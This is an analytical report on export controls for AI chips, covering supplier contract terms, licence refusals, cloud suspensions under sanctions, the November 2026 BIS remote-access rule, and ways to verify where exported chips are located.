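Nvidia's *Terms of Sale* (2025) cover its online shop, which sells to buyers in the United States and Europe. Nvidia can delay an order after accepting it, or "refuse to ship an Offering to you for any reason". The buyer generally cannot cancel without Nvidia's consent. Nvidia limits its liability to what the buyer paid and excludes the cost of finding a substitute. Customers ordering 20,000 H200 chips do not use the online shop, so these terms are better evidence of Nvidia's opening position than of what its largest customers sign.

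Supermicro, which builds AI servers, relies on a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event beyond its control prevents it from performing. The events listed in Supermicro's *Standard Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) include wars, strikes, parts shortages and "Seller's inability to obtain any export license". Supermicro may extend the delivery date for as long as the event delays it. The terms do not specify what happens to a deposit if the servers never ship.

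Applied Materials, which makes machines for chip factories, sets harsher terms. Under its *Semiconductor Equipment, Parts and Service Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025), if the company fails to get an export licence, it need not deliver the machine and does not break the contract. If export controls cause delays, the buyer must still meet its own obligations. Shipment dates are estimates, and all payments are "nonrefundable once made".

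Buyers of new machines normally pay 90% of the price at or after shipment, so many would have paid nothing by the time a government refused the licence. The no-refund clause matters more for refurbished machines, because Applied Materials asks for 30% of the price when it accepts the order.

A buyer who cancels also has to pay, and the charge depends on how much notice it gives.

| Days between cancellation and scheduled shipment | Charge, as a share of the price |
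|---|---|
| More than 365 | 0% |
| 90 to 365 | 30% |
| 60 to 89 | 50% |
| 30 to 59 | 60% |
| Fewer than 30 | 70% |

### A refused licence for 10,000 chips

Suppose a buyer orders 10,000 H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 each, or $300 million, and pays half in advance with money borrowed at 8% a year. If BIS refuses the licence nine months later, the buyer will have paid $9 million in interest on the $150 million deposit.

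The table compares two clauses. Under the no-refund clause, which follows Applied Materials' wording, the refusal is not a breach and the seller keeps what the buyer has paid. Under the refund clause, the contract ends and the seller returns the deposit without interest.

| | No-refund clause | Refund clause |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's lost deposit | $150 million | $0 |
| Buyer's interest | $9 million | $9 million |
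| **Buyer's total loss** | **$159 million** | **$9 million** |
| Seller's result if it resells the chips at full price | $150 million gain | No gain or loss |
| Seller's result if it resells them at 70% of the price | $60 million gain | $90 million loss |

The table shows the seller's results relative to completing the original sale. It leaves out the buyer's lost profits from an empty data centre, because suppliers' terms usually exclude liability for them whichever clause applies.

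Under the no-refund clause, the seller does better if BIS refuses the licence than if it grants it, so the seller has little reason to push for approval. An arbitrator might well decline to let a seller keep $150 million without delivering anything. But the buyer would have to bring the case, and Applied Materials' terms require confidential arbitration in San Francisco.

Cancelling early could cost the buyer even more. If it expected a refusal and pulled out 45 days before the shipment date, it would owe 60% of the price, or $180 million, under Applied Materials' scale. It would lose its whole deposit and have to pay another $30 million.

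A letter of credit would avoid most of this. The buyer's bank promises to pay the seller once the chips ship, so if BIS refuses the licence, the bank doesn't pay.

### The H20 and a $4.5 billion charge

Sellers can lose heavily too, especially on goods that only one country wants. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with earlier US export rules, and the chip had no obvious second market because customers elsewhere could buy better ones. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20. Nvidia then booked a $4.5 billion charge for stock it did not expect to sell and commitments to buy more from its suppliers, according to RCR Wireless News' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China*.

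In July Nvidia announced that US officials had assured it of licences for the H20, and it began applying for them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Bloomberg that the controls had been a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with China. If so, Nvidia and its Chinese customers could not have predicted in their contracts when the H20 would become available again.

The loss may explain the terms that Nvidia reportedly set for the H200. Techzine's *Nvidia demands full prepayment for H200 chips to China*, citing Reuters, reports that Chinese customers had to pay in full in advance and could not cancel, get a refund or change their orders. In exceptional cases, Nvidia would accept insurance or collateral instead of cash. Previously, Nvidia had sometimes let Chinese customers pay only a deposit. The new terms would have left the buyers with most of the risk that Beijing would block the chips.

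The reports rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many customers ever paid on these terms. Shilov, in *Nvidia to demand full upfront payment for H200 GPUs from China customers*, reports a claim that customers may have ordered more than two million chips, which at $30,000 each would have required more than $60 billion upfront. Nvidia still held a large stock of H200s in August, which suggests that most customers did not pay upfront.

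### Who gets scarce chips first?

A buyer with a licence and a good contract may still have to wait. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee in February 2026 that chips were hard to find and had long lead times (*UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). At the same hearing, Ben Richardson of the cloud company CoreWeave said its unfilled orders had grown from $23 billion to $55 billion in one quarter of 2025. Some of that growth probably came from contracts that run for years, so the figure does not only count orders delayed by shortages.

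Nvidia does not appear to publish how it ranks orders. In its shop terms, it only reserves the right to limit quantities. Applied Materials, which is more open about its system, asks buyers for a two-year forecast, updated every quarter, and a firm order at least 180 days before shipment. A large company that expands every year can meet these requirements more easily than a government planning its first AI data centre.

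US law can also put some customers ahead of others. Applied Materials' terms excuse late delivery if the company is filling "rated orders", which the US government prioritises under the Defense Production Act. A foreign buyer could therefore lose its place to an American defence contractor that ordered later. The January 2026 rule on chips for China similarly favours American commercial customers, because sellers must show that their exports will not delay American orders.

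The Uniform Commercial Code, which California and nearly every other US state have adopted for sales of goods, loosely limits a seller's choice of whom to supply. If an unforeseen event or a government rule leaves a seller able to fill only part of its orders, it must divide what it has among its customers in a "fair and reasonable" way. But it may set some aside for regular customers who have no current contract, and its contracts can give it more freedom.

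How Nvidia divides scarce chips among its customers can make a large difference. Suppose it had 100,000 H200s available in a quarter and orders for 150,000, including 20,000 for the Malaysian company. If Nvidia filled the same proportion of every order, the company would receive about 13,300. If Nvidia filled its largest customers' orders first, the company might receive none until the next quarter. The company would struggle to prove this was unfair, since it could not see the other customers' contracts.

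### The machine that ASML never delivered

ASML had a contract to sell SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine costing about $150 million. The sale failed even though the Dutch government had licensed the export in 2018, according to ITPro's *Report claims US pressured Dutch government to scrap China trade deal*.

The US government wanted to stop the sale but had no direct way to do so. At the time, it could require a licence for many high-tech goods shipped to China from other countries only if American components made up more than 25% of their value. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reports that the Commerce Department audited the machine and found that its American content was below that threshold.

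American officials turned to the Dutch government instead. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited Washington in July 2019, they gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. Soon afterwards, according to the electronics news site Evertiq, his government decided not to renew ASML's licence. It did not have to announce a refusal. In early 2020, Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Government Pressured Dutch Officials Against Giving Chinese Access to 7nm EUV* still described ASML as waiting for a renewal, and the company never delivered the machine.

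The Dutch government has since acted more openly. Around the start of 2024 it revoked a licence for machines that ASML was due to ship to a few Chinese customers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *ASML chip machines blocked from export to China* (2024). Pressure from Washington has continued, and in April 2026 Representative John Moolenaar asked the Secretary of State to seek curbs on some of ASML's older types of machine, as Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) reports. ASML planned to start shipping them to China that autumn.

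### Repairs, parts and software

A supplier keeps some control after delivery if the buyer needs its help to keep the equipment running. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and specialised parts. In 2024 the Biden administration reportedly urged the Dutch government to stop companies from servicing machines that Chinese customers had bought before the Dutch controls took effect (Fortune, *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines*, 2024).

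The Dutch government was later reported to be considering a similar step, with Prime Minister Dick Schoof unlikely to renew some of ASML's licences to service machines and replace parts in China. Data Center Dynamics' *Dutch govt to stop ASML from maintaining lithography gear* concluded that SMIC and Huawei would then be unable to make cutting-edge chips. That seems too strong, at least in the short run, because a machine without a service contract keeps working until an important part wears out, and its owner can take parts from other machines.

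AI chips need less servicing, so their owners can go longer without the supplier's support. Nvidia does not service or repair restricted chips, and says this is one reason data centres built on smuggled chips make little sense. But most chips would keep working without that support. If, for illustration, 5% of a buyer's 10,000 chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would still have about 8,600 working chips after three years.

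The network equipment that links the chips could cause trouble sooner, because one failed switch can affect many chips. Nvidia's *Enterprise Solution Support* covers replacements for such equipment, and a customer who loses that support has to find spares elsewhere.

Suppliers can also keep some control through software. Under its shop terms, Nvidia sells its chips but only licenses the software that runs on them. A buyer who stops receiving updates can keep using its current version, but security flaws will go unrepaired and new AI programs that need newer software may not run. Applied Materials' terms are stricter. Any breach of contract by the buyer automatically ends the software licence, so the buyer would keep the chipmaking machine but lose the right to run it.

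### Suspended cloud accounts

A customer who rents computing power can lose it within minutes, because the cloud company controls the accounts. AMD's *HPC Fund Terms of Use*, which cover remote access to AMD's hardware, let the company "immediately and without notice suspend or terminate" a user's access for even a "potential violation" of the restrictions.

Microsoft's suspension of services to Nayara Energy is the best-documented recent case of a commercial customer losing service because of sanctions, although it involved email and office tools as well as cloud access. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara, which runs a 400,000-barrel-a-day oil refinery in India. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft then suspended its services to the company, as Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy*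 (2025) reports.

Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, complaining that it could not access its own data although it had paid for its licences in full, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). The Indian legal news site Bar and Bench reports that Nayara also argued that neither Indian law nor its contract with Microsoft justified the suspension. Nayara used a provision of Indian arbitration law that lets a court protect a party while a contract dispute is pending.

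The court notified Microsoft on Monday 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services on Wednesday 30 July, before the hearing. Microsoft said in a statement that it was still talking to the European Union about continuing to serve Nayara, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025). The court closed the case and allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred, according to the trade-controls journal WorldECR (2025).

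Nayara described the outcome as a decision in its favour, but the court never had to rule on whether Microsoft had broken the contract. The case suggests that a customer has a better chance if the cloud company does business in the customer's country, where a local court has jurisdiction over it. Although Nayara succeeded quickly, it still went without services for several days, which might be too long for a bank or a hospital.

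The facts are less clear in the case of Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. President Trump imposed sanctions on him in February 2025. In May, AP reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had not stopped or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

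The two accounts agree on more than the dispute suggests. In a statement to the Danish press, Microsoft acknowledged "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services" and said it had been in touch with the ICC throughout the process. The court as a whole kept its service. Microsoft did not say in that statement whether it or the court had disconnected the official, Khan. Either way, he lost his service because of sanctions by a government that was not a party to Microsoft's contract with the ICC.

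Microsoft has also cut off a customer by its own choice. In September 2025 it disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after it began reviewing allegations that The Guardian had published. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, "We decide what products and services to offer to our customers". That freedom worries other governments, though many people outside Israel may have welcomed this use of it.

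British MPs raised this worry with Milward in February 2026. He replied that Microsoft would not stay in business for long if it willingly cut off its customers. He also said that the company would defend its government customers in American courts, and that it offered a version of its cloud, Azure Local, that can run some work without a connection for a time. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, was unconvinced, because the US government has more power over Microsoft than any foreign customer does.

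Microsoft has a strong commercial reason not to cut off a good customer on a whim, but this protects the customer much less if a sanctions order legally requires Microsoft to stop service.

### Can Nvidia switch off its chips remotely?

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over what it called serious security issues in the H20 chip. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology", according to *Nvidia warns of disaster*. The US government had recently promised to let the H20 back into China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* notes that American lawmakers were also proposing location checks for exported chips.

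Nvidia denied the claim a few days later in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, saying its chips did not and should not have kill switches (functions that let someone else disable a chip remotely) or backdoors (hidden ways in). It argued that a switch built into the hardware would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* quotes the company as calling the idea an "open invitation for disaster".

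Owners can already lock or wipe a stolen phone remotely, which Nvidia's critics could cite as a precedent for a kill switch in chips. Nvidia answered that a phone's owner chooses that software and can turn it off, and that the maker can repair its flaws. It contrasted the phone software with the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in access for the government, as PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) recounts. The comparison supports Nvidia's case against a compulsory kill switch, but it doesn't show what the H20 contains.

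Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and Nvidia would have lost customers around the world if it had admitted to a kill switch. The regulator's claim, as reported, included no technical evidence. No independent test appears to have found or ruled out a remote shut-off function in the H20. To rule one out, engineers would need to examine the chip's design and the low-level software that controls it, because a hidden function might respond only to a signal that a tester never tries.

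An owner can make it hard for outsiders to send its chips a shut-off command by keeping the chips off the internet and inspecting updates before installing them. These steps would not stop a timer hidden in the chip, and they are hardly practical for a data centre that rents computing power to customers over the internet.

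## How do the rules reach rented computing power and overseas subsidiaries?

US export controls apply when chips move or change hands. A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could therefore rent them in a third country such as Malaysia, or have a foreign subsidiary buy them in a country where chip sales needed no licence. BIS clarified its rules on subsidiaries in May 2026 and restricted large rentals in November.

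### How Chinese companies rented chips abroad

BIS used to treat renting out computing power as a service rather than an export. It reasoned, in a passage WilmerHale quotes, that a cloud company is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

In October 2023 BIS issued a rule requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule, which took effect that November, did not specify whether this covered chips that someone else owned and rented to a Chinese company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers, though smugglers probably took some chips to China.

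### The May 2026 guidance on subsidiaries

Since 17 November 2023, a foreign subsidiary has needed a licence to receive advanced chips if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether this requirement had lapsed too. If it had, a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Singapore could have bought Nvidia's B200s without a licence.

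It had not, as BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). An exporter therefore has to find out who ultimately owns the buyer, wherever the buyer is. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) advises exporters to trace ownership across their whole customer base.

BIS was more lenient about chips already in place, letting "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using and servicing them until further notice. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026), this included operators that might have received chips without a valid licence.

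### The 12 million TPP threshold

The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to certain data centres outside the United States. It applies if the exporter knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from Macau or group D:5 access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the combined TPP of all the chips involved. A company counts as Chinese, for example, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

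The more powerful the chip, the fewer it takes to exceed the threshold, as National Law Review calculates.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The threshold applies to how much computing power the restricted companies can use, not the size of the data centre. A Malaysian company with 20,000 H200s would exceed it by renting less than 4% of them to a Chinese developer.

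WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. At full speed, 758 H100s would need about five months to perform 10²⁵ operations, and OpenAI was using more than 2,000 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. But a customer can also use a cluster of this size to run models that someone else has trained. BIS wants to prevent both training and running models in this way, because it fears that advanced models could support cyber-espionage and weapons development.

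American companies also need this licence for data centres they run abroad, but not for those in the United States, because the chips there have not left the country. A Chinese company could therefore still rent H200s in Texas without triggering the new rule.

BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for users of online shops and social media. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS, and the customer may use the computing power only for this purpose. For example, a Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 H200s to recommend products to shoppers, but not to run a chatbot that answers questions about its products.

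### Linked data centres and the customer's customers

The threshold applies to a customer's combined computing power across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the chips between them. BIS counts data centres as linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. If a Chinese customer uses 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, it has access to about 12.7 million TPP and the operator's suppliers need a licence.

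If two unrelated Chinese customers use 400 chips each, the rule does not clearly say whether to add their use together, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

The rule also covers indirect use. If a start-up in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s and trains a model for a company in Shanghai, BIS treats the computing power as being for the Shanghai company, even though the start-up isn't Chinese. Holland & Knight note that the same applies if the start-up only takes part in the training or provides models to a Chinese company.

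Exporters therefore need to know their customers' customers. A server company selling to a data centre must find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. According to National Law Review, BIS included control as well as ownership so that Chinese companies could not escape the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, and the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping.

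This is hard for colocation operators, which house, power and cool chips that their customers own. The operators may not know who uses the chips. Most data-centre operators in Malaysia have also signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, according to an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

### Chips that are already installed

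The new control also covers chips that never move, because a change of end use counts as an in-country transfer. For example, a German operator that had installed H200s for local customers would need a licence before renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. Sellers now have to warn buyers about this requirement.

Operators that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough, and because BIS's review can take longer than 90 days, even an operator that applied on the day the rule took effect could miss the deadline.

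An operator may also struggle to tell whether it needs this licence, because BIS did not define "significant volume". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests it probably means more than 12 million TPP. Operators without a licence face "future export restrictions", which might mean they can't buy more chips, but BIS did not explain the phrase either.

These gaps may exist partly because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, rather than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

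BIS also said that some rentals had needed a licence all along. In its view, the 2023 phrase "for an entity" covers chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including one that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. This test has no 12 million TPP threshold, so it could apply to small data centres. BIS advised companies that had broken the requirement to report themselves.

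National Law Review treats this as a retroactive ban, and many operators would probably agree. They could point to BIS's published advice that providing computing capacity was not an export. BIS could answer that its advice covered the cloud service, not the earlier shipment of chips to the data centre. That distinction makes sense, but BIS could have explained it in 2023.

### Licences for five countries

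The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or moved within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. It reviews applications case by case and considers how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS (National Law Review, 2026).

These countries now face a less favourable standard than some countries that have needed licences for longer. According to A&O Shearman, BIS presumes approval for the UAE and for destinations in two other controlled groups, D:1 and D:4, unless a stricter rule applies.

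Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need the five-country licence. Instead, their suppliers must send BIS a monthly report listing the companies involved, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* calls this a "two-tier operating environment" in Singapore. Amazon can bring in 20,000 H200s and have its supplier report them afterwards, while a Singaporean competitor has to wait for a licence.

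The rule gives a Chinese company a better chance of renting the most powerful chips than of owning them. If a Chinese-owned data centre in the region applied to buy B200s, BIS would presume denial because of its parent company. If a Malaysian-owned data centre applied to buy the same chips and rent them to that parent, BIS would review the application case by case.

### What happens to contracts signed before the rule

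Suppose the Malaysian company ordered its 20,000 H200s in early 2026, when it needed no licence. By 19 November, 11,000 had arrived and the company had rented 3,000 of them to a Chinese developer.

| Chips on 19 November 2026 | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| 8,000 installed and rented to customers with no Chinese links | Nothing new, unless the use changes |
| 3,000 installed and rented to the Chinese developer | A licence by 17 February 2027 to continue |
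| 2,000 on their way to Malaysia | No licence, if they arrive by 19 December 2026 |
| 7,000 not yet shipped | A licence |

The 7,000 unshipped chips need a licence because they are going to Malaysia. If the company keeps renting 3,000 chips to the Chinese developer, the new data-centre control applies to them too, and BIS has another reason to hesitate over the licence.

The company could cut the developer back to 757 H200s, just below the threshold, and seek other customers for the remaining 2,243. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip, it would lose about $39 million a year until it found those customers. The developer might also claim damages if its contract did not allow for the cut. The server company might owe nothing for late delivery, because standard terms such as Supermicro's excuse a seller that cannot get an export licence.

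The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing rental contracts may not give operators the information or legal protection they now need. Operators may have to renegotiate with their customers, who may have to renegotiate with their own customers, all before mid-February.

Lenders are cautious too. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months. He said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, "If you can't tell a lender when the chips arrive, the financing waits". Some data-centre deals in Malaysia were on hold before the rule came out.

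### Reactions in Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore's government did not publicly oppose the rule. It called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Two ministries said they were discussing the details with US authorities and looking for ways to give Singaporean companies "trusted access".

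Malaysia has more at stake, since data-centre and cloud projects made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the rule could lower economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, in which data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of current construction is postponed.

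The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators must comply but asked Washington to clarify the requirements. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that his ministry planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had official word from the United States. The 90-day period was already running while the ministry waited.

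The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, played down the damage in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, arguing that Western cloud companies dominate the Malaysian market and mostly use the capacity themselves. If he is right, the American exemption protects much of the industry. But the ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers, so the government could not have known how much business was at risk.

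Malaysia plans a bill that would make data centres disclose how many controlled chips they import. This could help it persuade BIS that its controls are effective, but the government does not expect to bring the bill to Parliament until 2027. In the meantime, it has told operators not to serve Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under investigation over alleged diversion, or six related companies that the United States has blacklisted.

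### Does BIS have the power to do this?

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology, but it does not expressly mention renting out computing power. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items over the internet. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but it has not become law. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

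BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. WilmerHale therefore finds it unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the November rule. This support does not prove that BIS lacks the authority, since an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has.

BIS defends the rule as a "logical extension of existing controls". A Chinese company already needed a licence to receive the chips, and it can train the same model whether it owns them or rents them. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that BIS now treats remote access as a form of diversion, with much the same risks as shipping the chips to China.

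That is a good policy argument, but the legal case is stronger for some parts of the rule than for others. BIS has a strong case for requiring a licence for a new shipment, because it has long restricted exports according to their end use. It also has a reasonable argument for covering installed chips that an operator starts renting to Chinese companies, since its regulations define a change of end use as an in-country transfer.

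The 90-day deadline is harder to justify. An operator that has served the same Chinese customer since 2024 has not exported anything or changed how it uses its chips. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. BIS could instead rely on its reading of the 2023 rule, but only for customers that use more than half of a data centre's computing power.

A court may never decide the question. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the usual judicial review, so a challenger would probably have to show that BIS had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Few operators would want to sue while they need BIS's approval for their next shipment of chips.

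## How can anyone check where chips are and who uses them?

In its November 2026 rule, BIS expects sellers to know about events that may happen long after delivery, such as a Malaysian data centre renting 1,000 H200s to a Chinese developer. To enforce this, someone has to find out where the chips are, who controls them and what they compute. Each question needs its own checks, because a chip can sit in the approved building in Kuala Lumpur while a company in Shanghai trains a model on it.

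In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare ten methods they think could be in use within about a year.

| Method | Who would carry it out | Effectiveness | What the data centre has to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where are the chips?** | | | |
| Checks of export documents | BIS, the exporter or an auditor | Low | Nothing beyond its shipping and delivery records |
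| On-site inspections | BIS or an auditor | High | Visitors, who see its inventory and floor plan |
| Fixed video cameras | BIS or an auditor | Medium | Cameras in its server rooms |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | BIS or an auditor | Medium | Staff who carry a camera and follow instructions |
| Random recall of chips | BIS or an auditor picks the chips, and the owner sends them | High | Giving up chips at 24 to 48 hours' notice |
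| Timing a chip's reply | The chip maker sets it up, and the exporter or owner runs the check | High | Extra software and a network connection |
| **Who controls them?** | | | |
| Stricter customer checks | The exporter or an auditor | Medium | Details of its owners, directors and plans |
| Audits of those checks | An auditor, with BIS reviewing the results | Medium | Nothing new, since the exporter supplies the records |
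| **What do they compute?** | | | |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | An auditor | Low | A declaration of what the chips are for |
| Audits of rented computing power | The cloud company reports to BIS or an auditor | Medium | Opening its allocation and billing records |

A "high" rating means state-backed buyers, shell companies and professional smugglers would find the method hard to evade. A sophisticated buyer could evade a "medium" method, and a buyer with moderate resources could evade a "low" one. The ratings are the two researchers' judgements, not test results. The auditors would also need accreditation from BIS, which has no scheme for this yet.

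### Documents, inspections and cameras

An auditor checks documents by picking a sample of chips and tracing them from the factory to the data centre through the licence, invoices, transport records and warehouse logs. The trail can be long, because Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers, and a few large distributors pass chips on to many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald think document checks are most useful for confirming that American companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. Forged papers or a complicated corporate structure can hide other sales to those customers.

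An inspector can visit a data centre, compare serial numbers with a list and check that the machines work. But BIS often lacks an up-to-date list, because licence applications and export filings record what sellers shipped, not what is there now, and the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Data centres with validated end-user status, which has since been abolished, had to keep such logs and report twice a year.

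Inspections also take a lot of staff time, and BIS has a small budget for its task. Nor are they foolproof. In a 2026 case involving the server maker Supermicro, US prosecutors allege that inspectors were shown dummy machines. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore reserve visits for high-risk exports and cases where another check has found something suspicious.

Video is a cheaper way to check chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, uses cameras in sealed housings to monitor nuclear material. In a data centre, fixed cameras could monitor the racks continuously, or an auditor could direct an employee with a camera to particular servers. AI can now generate convincing live video, so the auditor would make unplanned requests, such as asking the employee to hold up a code or open a certain rack.

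Inspections and cameras can miss activity at undeclared sites. The IAEA discovered this weakness in Iraq, where its inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons programme. Similarly, even a faultless inspection in Kuala Lumpur would confirm that the listed chips were there but would not find chips that another buyer had sent to an undeclared site.

### Timing a chip's reply

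A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based verification, uses this limit to check where a chip is.

The method depends on attestation, a chip's cryptographic proof of its own identity. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip. The chip can use the key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed it. A check then works like this:

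1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a new random number, the challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key.
3. The chip sends the signed number back, and the server stops the clock.
4. The server checks the signature, so it knows that the right chip answered and did not reuse an old reply.
5. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

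The signal has to travel both ways, so only half the time counts towards the distance:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach the chip and return, the chip is within 1,000 km of the sender. It is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and both the network equipment and the signing add delays.

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore checks the Malaysian company's H200s in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. The quickest possible reply would take about 3 milliseconds. If the reply actually took 8 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 800 km of Singapore, an area that includes mainland Malaysia and much of the Indonesian island of Sumatra, but no part of China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. The check can therefore rule out China, but it can't prove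 that the chip is in Malaysia.

Using several servers can narrow the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. But the method could hardly distinguish Hong Kong from Shenzhen, because the two city centres are only about 30 km apart, which changes the round trip by just 0.3 milliseconds. A slow reply may also mean either that the chip is far away or that the network is busy.

Satellite positioning would be more precise than timing, but its signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls and are too easy to fake, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, argues that timing is harder to falsify than GPS and still precise enough for export controls.

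Developers have built a rudimentary version of location verification for the H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also reports a successful demonstration. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how accurately the method locates large numbers of chips in working data centres. Such measurements would show how many false alarms BIS should expect.

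The cost is small for a company of Nvidia's size. IAPS originally estimated that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald estimate more: under $1 million for the chips' internal software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. At the rate it reported in August 2026, Nvidia takes in $12.5 million about every 17 minutes.

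The method cannot locate chips that are switched off, so it could not have found the roughly 600,000 H200s that CNA's sources said were in storage in Hong Kong. This is a serious gap because, as Transformer reports, investigations have found that smugglers typically divert chips in transit. A central register of chips would help to close it. For example, if the Malaysian company had told BIS that 20,000 chips would be running by March and 5,000 of them never responded, BIS would know which company to ask about them.

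The "high" rating seems too generous when a state is helping the buyer, because timings can be distorted and the results are only as trustworthy as the landmark servers and the keys inside the chips. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the method but accepts that software is easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware would be. It argues that a large smuggling operation would have to falsify the location of many thousands of chips at once. This gives more reason to expect the method to catch large diversions than small ones.

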